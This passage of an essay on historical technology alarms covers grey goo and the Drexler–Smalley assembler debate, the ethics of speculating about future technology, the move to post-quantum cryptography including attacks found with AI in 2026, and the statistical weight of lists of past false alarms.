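Joy was most worried about self-replication. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large factories, but he thought individuals or small groups might need little more than knowledge to use the new technologies. A weapon that copied itself could also do far more damage than its makers could have done by hand. He therefore called for "relinquishment", meaning that scientists would give up some lines of research.

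Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better answer. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, objected that forecasters with tunnel vision overlook how society shapes a technology as it develops. That is a good criticism of forecasts that cover decades, but society would have little time to influence an accident that unfolds in days.

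No government gave up nanotechnology. US federal spending on it rose from about $460 million in 2001 to about $1.2 billion in 2005, so the fear did not stop politicians from funding the field as a whole. The claim that the fear did harm concerns Drexler's part of the field, which received almost none of the money.

### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was a leading advocate of the American programme. He criticised the idea of assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control the many atoms involved in a chemical reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, he said, because they would be made of atoms themselves. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

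Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three other letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without them. His machines would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, where the atoms would rearrange themselves as in any other reaction.

Smalley accepted the comparison but used it to argue against Drexler. He wrote that enzymes work in water and so cannot make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he argued, they would need a kind of chemistry nobody had discovered.

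Drexler answered that he was describing a factory, not a cell. Conveyors would bring the molecules together, and controlling their positions would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected machines to perform about a million such steps a second as reliably as a computer switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose another.

In his final letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

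Drexler was right that the fingers were a straw man. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water, because chemists had been using some of them in organic solvents since the 1980s. In his remarks about enzymes, Smalley conceded that assemblers could do precise chemistry only if they were limited to what living things can make, but the Foresight Institute presented this as a concession about assemblers in general. Smalley's point about the list of reactions was much harder to answer, because Drexler had calculations but no working factory. In 2003 a Japanese team had used mechanical force alone to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back. The list was therefore not empty, but this result was still far from a machine that can build another machine.

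### Did the alarm cost Drexler his field?

Smalley had another reason to attack assemblers. Baum reports that Smalley believed talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology, and in his last letter Smalley complained that Drexler and his circle had "scared our children". He had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half of the children assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them.

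Businesses had a similar motive. The New Atlantis (2004) reports that Mark Modzelewski, who spoke for the nanotechnology industry, dismissed Drexler's ideas as fantasies, even though lawmakers thought they were funding those ideas. On this account, Drexler's promises helped raise money for people who found his warnings embarrassing. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) likewise says that American policy excluded molecular assembly. However, both publications sympathised with Drexler, and neither shows an official rejecting a good proposal out of fear of grey goo.

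The timing fits both explanations. Smalley wrote to Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology, and he published his attack only after Joy's essay had made grey goo famous. But other scientists had technical doubts before then. The chemist David Jones, for example, had dismissed such machines in *Nature* in 1995. Drexler's own complaint to Smalley was about disbelief rather than fear. He said the illusion that molecular manufacturing was infeasible had impeded American progress.

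Drexler wanted an independent scientific review and got something close to one. In December 2003 Congress ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", a term that usually describes ordinary chemistry. The National Research Council carried out the study and also considered Drexler's proposals. It concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the factories he proposed would be, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. This was more favourable to Drexler than Smalley's assessment had been, but it did not justify a large engineering programme.

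Other countries provide a rough test of what would have happened without the American quarrel. In 2008 the main British funder of physical science gave Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham a five-year grant to try some of the proposed reactions on diamond. Neither his group nor any other has built an assembler. Scientists elsewhere may have followed the Americans' lead, but if American embarrassment had been the main obstacle, somebody abroad would probably have got further by now.

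The technical doubts are therefore enough to explain why Drexler got no programme. Fear of grey goo probably made his opponents more hostile, and may have prevented some modest experiments. Little was lost unless assemblers are possible, in which case people have gone without great benefits, though anyone who took Drexler's warning seriously might be glad of the delay.

### Drexler revises his warning

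By 2004 Drexler was trying to correct the fear he had started. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays “grey goo” myths*, published by innovations report, announced a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American advocacy group. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves unaided. A desktop factory could build another, doubling output each time, but its parts would be fixed in place and it would need people to supply instructions and purified chemicals, so nothing in it could escape and consume living things.

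Drexler had already described factories like this in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, so for about a decade the public feared a machine that he no longer thought necessary. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'* he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and complained about confused press coverage. He and Phoenix still held that runaway replicators were physically possible, so grey goo does not quite count as a false alarm. But they had shown that, if their design works, nobody would need to risk causing it by accident.

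### Did grey goo distract people from toxic particles?

Phoenix and Drexler also argued that scaremongering about grey goo was distracting from more important issues. Britain is the best place to check this claim because it had both a grey goo scare and an official inquiry.

In spring 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies*, a French embassy bulletin (Prost 2004), attributes the idea to his reading of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about a swarm of nanomachines. Charles wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the phrase and did not believe in the scenario. *When small is not always beautiful* reports that he was concerned poorly supervised nanotechnology might bring upsets like thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects. Meanwhile, campaigners were demanding a moratorium because they feared tiny particles might damage human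 cells.

In June 2003 the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. In the foreword to HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005), he wrote that he wanted a regulatory system that would address public concerns. Corporate Watch (2004), a campaign group, suspected him of trying to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe.

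Fear of self-replicating nanomachines, or "grey goo", did not distract the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering from nearer risks. Their report, summarised in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (Royal Society, 2004), called for immediate research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to control people's exposure to them. Nanoparticles were already in some sunscreens and other products. A gram of very small particles has far more surface than a gram of large ones, so a familiar substance may become more reactive, and some particles are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The academies discussed grey goo in an annex and saw no sign that anyone could make it.

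Public anxiety, partly about an imaginary machine, had helped to produce a careful study of a real hazard, but it led to little funding for research. The academies wanted a research centre costing £5 million to £6 million a year, and the government declined to set one up. In 2007 the government's own scientific advisers found that spending on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials had averaged only about £600,000 a year.

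In the United States, such spending rose from about $35 million in 2005 to about $90 million in 2010. Little of that increase can be credited to fear of grey goo, because toxicologists had by then found that carbon nanotubes could injure the lungs of rats and mice. But there is also little evidence that worrying about grey goo led anyone to neglect nanoparticles.

### Nordmann and Roache on speculative ethics

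The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the complaint about distraction into a general argument in *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007), which criticises ethicists who begin with a mere possibility and end with a demand for action. They might say, for example, that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, people need to prepare for an age of global abundance. Nordmann argues that the "if" is then forgotten, and readers end up debating how to run an economy that nobody has any reason to expect.

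Nordmann wants people to examine the "if" first. He contrasts nanotechnology with global warming, where the public and politicians made sure the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, before they looked for remedies. He also distinguishes what the laws of nature permit from what engineers can build, which is the gap between Drexler's calculations and a working assembler. He adds that ethical concern is limited, so people who devote it to implausible futures have less for technologies already in use. The physicist Richard Jones took up this last point in *Against nanoethics*.

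Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied in 2008 that the concern about speculation is a distraction. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever does most to protect what is valuable, whether or not it is current or likely, and that a terrible enough outcome can justify preparation even if it is very improbable. She added that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

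Roache is right that a problem is not important just because it is current. Her position is also stronger when preparation takes a long time, since people who wait until a danger is credible may have too little time left. But her rule requires some estimate of probability, and Nordmann argues that enthusiasts rarely supply an honest one. As in the earlier worked example, preparing for an enormous disaster may still be worth very little if the preparation is unlikely to fit the eventual technology. Grunwald, who studies technology assessment, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies as long as the people speculating make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he does not count it as applied ethics.

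Nordmann's claim that ethical concern is scarce holds for a single ethicist with limited time, but it is less convincing for a whole society. In Britain, for example, worry about an implausible future helped draw attention to a present hazard.

Nordmann's own judgements about which futures were incredible have a mixed record. He has been right so far about molecular manufacturing. But he also mocked a forecast that paralysed patients with brain implants, who could then send a computer about five letters a minute, might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023 a woman who had lost her speech to motor neurone disease used an implant to reach 62 words a minute, more than a third of normal speed. The forecast was too optimistic, but it was closer than Nordmann expected. Her implant did, however, decode attempts to speak rather than thoughts, a distinction he had insisted on.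 Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence by 2050. Nordmann gave this as another example of an incredible future, but few people who work on AI would now call that possibility incredible.

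## Was it worth preparing for quantum computers decades ahead?

Cryptographers prepared for quantum computers that did not yet exist, but they knew what those computers would do. By contrast, nobody could test the Foresight Institute's safety rules for molecular assemblers, because nobody knew how to build one.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that strangers can read. They use public-key cryptography, which depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest such systems, each user publishes a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. The multiplication takes an instant, but an ordinary computer using any published method would need longer than the age of the universe to recover the primes from a typical 617-digit number. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative, relies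 on a different calculation that is also very hard to reverse. Both systems can produce digital signatures, which show that a payment or a software update came from its supposed sender.

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could reverse such calculations far more efficiently, as Gongora recounts in *Digital security*. Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can divide successive powers of a smaller number, such as 7 (7, 49, 343 and 2,401), by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and they repeat in a cycle of four. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15.

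For a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process all the powers together so that the wrong cycle lengths mostly cancel out and the right one remains.

In 2001 researchers at IBM used seven quantum bits, or qubits, to factor 15. The largest machines of 2026 have a few thousand error-prone qubits, according to *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Breaking RSA would take many more, but the estimates have been falling. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, co-wrote a 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits, and his 2025 estimate was under a million.

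### Why start before the machine exists?

In May 2006 researchers met in Leuven, Belgium, for the first international workshop on *post-quantum cryptography*, meaning cryptography that runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. AI Impacts could not rate this meeting in its survey of early efforts. Some of the mathematics dated from 1978, when Robert McEliece published a system based on error-correcting codes. Nobody had found a way to use Shor's method against it.

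Starting so early made sense partly because a spy can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a quantum computer can decrypt it. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that adversaries were already doing this, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN. Outsiders can't easily check how common it is, because copying leaves little trace. Some of the stolen data would still be useful decades later. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* points out that a bank customer can change a password after a breach, but not a fingerprint.

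Replacing encryption is also slow. The US government approved a cipher called DES in 1977 and did not withdraw its approval until 2005, although people had broken it repeatedly by the late 1990s. Many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, so owners have to update each one separately.

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca combined these two delays in a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until a large quantum computer exists. Some secrets will leak if

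*x* + *y* > *z*

because someone may send the last message under the old system after *y* years, and it has to stay secret for another *x*.

The time needed to switch to new encryption, *y*, has turned out to be long. The American competition to choose new standards took almost eight years, and the British roadmap of March 2025 (NCSC, *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*) allows until 2035 to finish installing them, which makes about 18 years in total. If a quantum computer arrived in 2035, anyone who wanted to protect a secret for 20 years should have started in 1997, nine years before the Leuven workshop. Most internet traffic does not need to stay secret that long, so the case for starting early is much weaker for a shopping order or a weather forecast.

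Signatures are less urgent for a similar reason, since nobody can use a future machine to forge a payment that a bank has already settled. An American executive order of June 2026 therefore gives agencies until the end of 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, and another year for signatures. Some hardware is an exception because it checks its software with a signature key that owners cannot easily change. A satellite or power-station controller bought today may need the new signatures from the start.

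### A competition to break codes

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers everywhere to propose replacements. It received 82 proposals by the deadline a year later, published the 69 that met its requirements, and asked everyone to try to break them. Researchers broke several within weeks.

Two of the best-known failures came much later. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was a finalist when Ward Beullens of IBM showed in February 2022 that he could recover a secret key from its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, had attracted support because its keys were unusually short. NIST advanced it to a further round of study that July. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru in Leuven announced an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.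 Their attack used a theorem published in 1997 for quite different purposes.

These attacks gave cryptographers feedback that people preparing for a distant danger often lack. A code meant to resist quantum computers also has to resist ordinary ones, so researchers could immediately test it against ordinary computers. They could study quantum attacks only in theory, but that was also how Shor had worked out his.

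One successful attack proves that a scheme is weak, but years of failed attacks only make it more likely that the scheme is strong. SIKE's basic idea had survived for 11 years before an attack broke it.

NIST published its first three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem is to solve simple equations after a small random error has been added to each. The equations are easy to solve without the errors, but with them and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a practical way to recover the answer. The third standard, SLH-DSA, makes signatures from hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. Its signatures are much larger than ML-DSA's, but cryptographers have more confidence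 in the mathematics.

AI systems have since begun to find attacks too. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The model took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No working system used HAWK, so the attack harmed nobody. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was still choosing new ones. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green adds that anyone can check an attack like this by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys.

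### What it cost, and the case for waiting

Developing the new codes was cheap, because for most of the time between 2006 and 2024 the main expense was the salaries of a fairly small number of researchers. Installing the codes costs far more. In 2024 the White House estimated that federal agencies would spend about $7.1 billion on this by 2035, not counting military and intelligence systems. The new codes also take up more room. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes and the smallest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856.

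LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared the complexity of the change to that of the Year 2000 repair. The comparison should worry taxpayers as well as engineers, because much of the Year 2000 money was spent checking machines that did not matter.

Some people doubt that the quantum computer will ever come. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist in New Zealand, has argued that experiments in quantum factoring show almost no progress. In 2025 he and Stephan Neuhaus matched the published quantum factoring records with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog, to show that experimenters had chosen numbers that were easy to factor. In December 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) still described quantum computing as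 far from a reality, though Knodel supported the move to new codes.

One security expert told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, that attackers rarely attack the cryptography itself, even when it is bad, and instead exploit faults in the software around it. A hospital with a fixed budget might protect its patients better by fixing those faults before replacing its cryptography.

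Moving too quickly could also have done harm. A government that switched entirely to SIKE in 2020 would have replaced a code that nobody could break with one that an ordinary computer could break in an hour. Engineers can avoid most of this risk by using a *hybrid*, which combines an old code with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

The sceptics reasonably object to heavy spending on installing the new codes before they had been tested, but their case against the research is weak. Small experimental machines are poor evidence of when a large one will arrive, and the research cost so little that even a modest chance of a quantum computer justified it. Cryptographers also roughly followed the approach Collingridge would have advised, spending little while the codes were easy to change and asking everyone else to spend money only after years of attempts to break them.

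### The warnings of December 2026

The first serious threat to encryption in use came from discoveries disclosed by AI companies rather than from quantum computers. On 2 December 2026 the NSA said these discoveries affected the security of some cryptography then in use, and told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The two companies said that NIST's new standards use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. They also said they would replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now as previously planned.

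Cryptographers therefore already had a defence against a danger that AI had uncovered, because they had designed one against quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Whitehouse as saying that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Cloudflare, an internet company, gave a similar figure of 73% for human traffic reaching its own network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. If cryptographers had waited for evidence that somebody could break the old codes, NIST might have been issuing its first call for proposals that week. AI might have made that competition faster than the real one, but it would also have helped the attackers.

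Nobody outside a small circle can yet say how much harm the preparation prevented. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, as Szilard wanted physicists to do. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, according to Hindustan Times. Whitehouse would not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. If one is needed, AI has made the original threat worse rather than created a new one. The NSA, however, described the discoveries as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing".

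The NSA and two other US agencies also judged that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, and Britain left its deadlines unchanged. Whitehouse said the discovery, even if unexpected, was broadly among the scenarios his agency had considered, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

The 70% figure overstates Britain's readiness. A few browser makers and internet companies can protect an enormous amount of traffic by updating their software, without their customers having to do anything. Whitehouse expected the internal networks of large organisations to need much more work. These networks account for little public traffic but may run railways or hospitals. Gongora, whose colleague develops post-quantum encryption, writes that organisations consistently accept that they must act, then ask whether it could wait a few more years.

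### Could the new codes fall too?

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a separate set of results about lattices, found by another unreleased Claude model. The most important was a quantum algorithm for certain problems about *structured* lattices, whose repeating patterns keep keys short. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices. The new algorithm exploits the repeating patterns, as cryptographers had long worried an attacker might.

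The algorithm matters mainly for what happens as the problem grows. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, its running time for a fixed number of components is roughly

*n*^(*c* × log *n*)

where *n* is the size of each component of the lattice and *c* is a constant. This grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*, so making the components bigger adds less security than people had thought. But the standards keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding components, which makes the new attack far more expensive.

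The attack is far from practical at the sizes people use. CIRG reports that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. For comparison, trying every possible 128-bit key takes 2^128 guesses. Older attacks on the standards are also impractical, though they would need much less computing than the new one. NIST (2026) reviewed the results and said it remained confident in its standards.

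CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Its other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give an attacker fewer patterns to exploit.

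If structured lattices failed, people could still sign documents with SLH-DSA, but NIST has no finished alternative to ML-KEM for agreeing on keys. It chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, in March 2025, but the standard was still incomplete in December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). CIRG wants standards bodies to prioritize cryptographic methods based on more varied mathematics, even if they are less efficient. It still advises everyone to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort than the new attack requires.

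The outcome was therefore partly luck. The secret discoveries happened to affect codes that people were already replacing, and the published ones only slightly weakened the replacements. If it had been the other way round, governments would have spent years moving everyone to the weaker system. Hybrids would have limited the damage, as would systems that let engineers swap one code for another without rebuilding everything. Both are general preparation, because they help whichever code fails, whereas a particular lattice scheme is specific preparation.

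### Why this preparation went better than most

Shor's paper showed cryptographers which calculations a quantum computer could reverse, so they knew what to replace and could rule out replacements with the same weakness. The only uncertainty was when such a computer would be built. Wiener and Good had no comparably precise description of the machines that worried them, and the biologists of 1974 did not know which organisms, if any, would be dangerous.

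Cryptographers could also test the defences, and they had good reason to look hard for flaws, because a cryptographer can build a career on breaking a colleague's scheme. At Asilomar, by contrast, few scientists would have gained anything by proving their own experiments dangerous.

A shared standard then put the research into practice. Two computers can communicate securely only if they use the same code, so a dozen excellent but incompatible schemes would have helped little. NIST ran an open competition that researchers in many countries entered, and the NSA based its requirements for secret government networks on the winners, according to Wash100's *NSA Issues Advisory on Future Quantum-Resistant Algorithm Requirements; Rob Joyce Quoted*. If everybody relies on one standard, a single mathematical discovery could expose them all at once, which is why CIRG wants several.

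A bank and its customers are safer once they install the new codes, whatever a foreign intelligence agency does, whereas the ban on gas shells depended on the enemy's good faith.

Finally, hardly anyone had to give up anything they wanted. Post-quantum codes do the same job as the old ones, though they require some extra data and a great deal of maintenance, and physicists remained free to build quantum computers for chemistry or medicine. The preparation also did not speed up the danger. Shor's discovery gave intelligence agencies a strong reason to pay for quantum computers, but better codes make those computers less useful for spying.

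## What do lists of past false alarms prove?

Cryptographers could test their work by attacking it, but nobody can test whether a machine that doesn't exist yet will escape control. People who doubt the danger of AI often turn to history instead. They argue that earlier generations feared writing, coffee, bicycles and television, that society flourished anyway, and that fears of AI therefore deserve less weight.

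Examples of false alarms are easy to find because enthusiasts collect them. The Pessimists Archive says in Freethink's *Today, people fear Twitter. In the 1850s, they feared telegrams* that it exists to remind people of the "hysteria, technophobia, and moral panic" that often greets new things. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University has built Techlashed, an interactive timeline of technology panics. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* takes nine scares from Techlashed, including Socrates' worry that writing would weaken memory and the 1890s fear that cycling would disfigure riders with "bicycle face". All nine technologies are now part of ordinary life, and Dossier predicts that AI will be too.

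Several commentators made similar arguments in the autumn of 2026. Schlott, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in November, called history "a helpful guide for what can often feel like unprecedented times". *Free AI* (2026), John Stossel's Townhall column, cited failed forecasts about jobs, including one that automation would cause 15% unemployment.

A careful defender of these lists would use them to argue that alarm is poor evidence of danger, not that AI is safe, because people become alarmed about new technologies whether or not they are dangerous. Dossier suggests that this happens because the jobs a machine destroys disappear at once and in plain sight, while the jobs it creates appear slowly and somewhere else. Cash machines were expected to replace bank tellers, but the number of tellers rose for decades because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.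 Kitson cites a 1999 paper in *Science* by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found that the volume of media coverage predicted public fear and the actual risk did not.

This is a good reason to discount the amount of public worry about AI, but not to discount an argument or an experiment. Past fears about bicycles don't make Wiener's point about machines that follow instructions too literally any stronger or weaker. Kitson also concedes that the loudest alarms now come from the people who build AI rather than from outside moralists, which was not true of most of the older scares.

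### Scott Alexander on coffee

In 2024, the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to someone who had argued that AI would be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. Alexander compared this to reasoning that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. The coffee example shows only that an alarm can be false.

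On Alexander's more charitable reading, the coffee example may be meant to remind readers of many other needless panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, and so to suggest a general rule. But it is just as easy to recall tobacco, leaded petrol, global warming and the painkiller OxyContin, which people worried about too little. Anyone who relies on the rule needs to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. He puts the difficulty of showing this somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

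Leaded petrol is a particularly good counterexample because a warning came early. American filling stations began selling it in 1923. Two years later Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhausts would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. The United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for ordinary cars until 1996.

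Radiation is another case. Mazur (1996) recounts in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* that about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium between 1917 and 1924, shaping their brushes with their tongues. By 1931, 18 of them were dead. Starting in 1925, Harrison Martland published studies of the dial painters and warned that ten millionths of a gram of radium in the skeleton could kill. Factories changed how they painted dials, but doctors kept treating acne and infected tonsils with X-rays, probably exposing millions of people to dangerous doses. Mazur had his own tonsils treated this way in 1944. Even Martland aimed his wider warnings at quacks who sold radioactive water, not at his colleagues.

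Alexander admits that his own side argues from single examples too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Szilard thought of one. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. He later saw that it had the same form as the coffee argument: at least one thing that an expert called impossible was possible, so superintelligent AI may be possible. The example refutes only people who are absolutely certain, and few people are. Experts have also correctly called perpetual motion machines impossible. Russell picked a case in which the expert was wrong, just as the Pessimists Archive picks panics that came to nothing.

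### How much should one example count?

How much an example proves depends a great deal on how somebody found it. Alexander illustrates this with the war in Ukraine. If you happen to learn that Russia has good tanks, that is slight evidence that it will win. The same fact is almost no evidence when it comes from someone who was looking for points in Russia's favour, because Russia was bound to be better at something.

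Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the difference. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a new technology and relies entirely on the record of past alarms. She thinks the share of such alarms that are false is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. She therefore puts the chance that the new alarm is real at 30%, halfway between 10% and 50%.

She then draws one past alarm at random, and it turns out to have been false. This had a 90% chance of happening if most alarms are false and a 50% chance if only half are. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that 90% of alarms are false rises to

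(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

Her estimate for the new alarm becomes 0.64 × 10% + 0.36 × 50%, or about 24%.

Now suppose a friend who wants to reassure her looks through ten past alarms until he finds a false one. He will almost certainly find one, because even if half of all alarms are real, the chance that all ten are real is only 1 in 1,024. She therefore learns almost nothing from his example about which rate is correct.

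| What the observer learns | Her estimate that the new alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| One alarm, drawn at random, was false | 24% |
| One false alarm, found by someone who searched ten for it | 29.99% |
| Nine alarms, drawn at random, were all false | 10% |
| Nine false alarms, found by someone who searched 200 for them | 30% |

A list of nine false alarms like Dossier's would thus be strong evidence if someone had drawn the cases blindly, but it is nearly worthless if they were picked from a large collection to make a point.

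Direct evidence about a new technology can outweigh even a fair sample of past alarms. Suppose engineers discovered something that was ten times as likely to be found if the danger was real as if it was not. An observer who had lowered their estimate of the danger to 10% would then have to raise it to about 53%. The example also assumes that the new technology belongs with the old ones. People have to choose a reference class, and a list of household gadgets will give a more comforting answer than a list of weapons.

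### Were the mocked warnings wrong?

Some of the alarms on these lists were at least partly right. Alexander notes that the rulers who feared coffee thought coffee houses would breed revolution. Charles II of England ordered them closed in December 1675 but gave up within two weeks. People did later organise in coffee houses, and this contributed to the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and the French Revolution.

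algon33's *the doomers were right* (2025) extends this defence to other mocked warnings. It argues that the doomsayers were often right about which way things would go, but concedes that they got many details wrong and often relied on a mood rather than a model of what would happen. They said coffee would destroy society, for example, when they should have said it would help rebels meet. The damage was smaller than they expected and the benefits were perhaps larger.

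This is a useful correction, but it makes the warnings very hard to prove wrong. If any social change after a technology arrives counts as support for a warning, almost every warning will turn out to be partly right. A king was right to fear revolution, but someone deciding whether to allow coffee needed to know whether the revolution would be bad. People who grew up with a technology are also poor judges of what was lost when it arrived, because it helped form their tastes. Most readers today, for example, don't miss the trained memory that Socrates valued.

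Other warnings were mistaken but sensible. In the 1950s many Americans regarded opponents of adding fluoride to drinking water as cranks, and some opponents did call it a step towards socialism. But health officials were promoting it nationally by 1951, when a ten-year trial begun in 1945 was barely half finished. Mazur calls this reckless, although later evidence gave better support for fluoridation's safety. The alarm looks false in hindsight but fairly reasonable given what was known at the time, a distinction that lists of panics don't record.

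Some of the panics on these lists may hardly have happened. According to The Washington Post's *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* probably frightened fewer than 50 Americans into running outside, though it supposedly sent up to a million into the streets. Newspapers exaggerated the panic, and social scientists and historians then repeated the story.

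Not every great invention causes a scare, contrary to Dossier's claim. In March 2026 the writer Andrew Heisel reported in *The New York Times*, in a passage Currier quotes, that he had reviewed more than 40,000 articles and found no panic over the telephone. Yet telephones could be dangerous. Al Jazeera's *150 عاما على "ألو" الأولى*, an Arabic account of Heisel's work, describes a man who died in 1911 when he lifted a receiver whose wires had touched a power line. One case is enough to refute a claim about every technology, but it cannot show how often new technologies were received calmly.

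The lists also leave out technologies that people abandoned. Dossier stresses that all nine of its technologies are now part of ordinary life, but such a list could not include leaded petrol, because governments banned it once they accepted that it was poisonous.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to count alleged false alarms rather than rely on anecdotes. They searched books and papers, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88 cases in which somebody claimed that regulators had overreacted. Many came from a few critics of regulation. More than two dozen appear in the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which includes both dangers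 it considers imaginary and dangers it considers real but exaggerated.

The researchers counted a case as a *regulatory false positive* only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent. Four cases met both conditions. Hansen and Tickner list the verdict on every case in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency.

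| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
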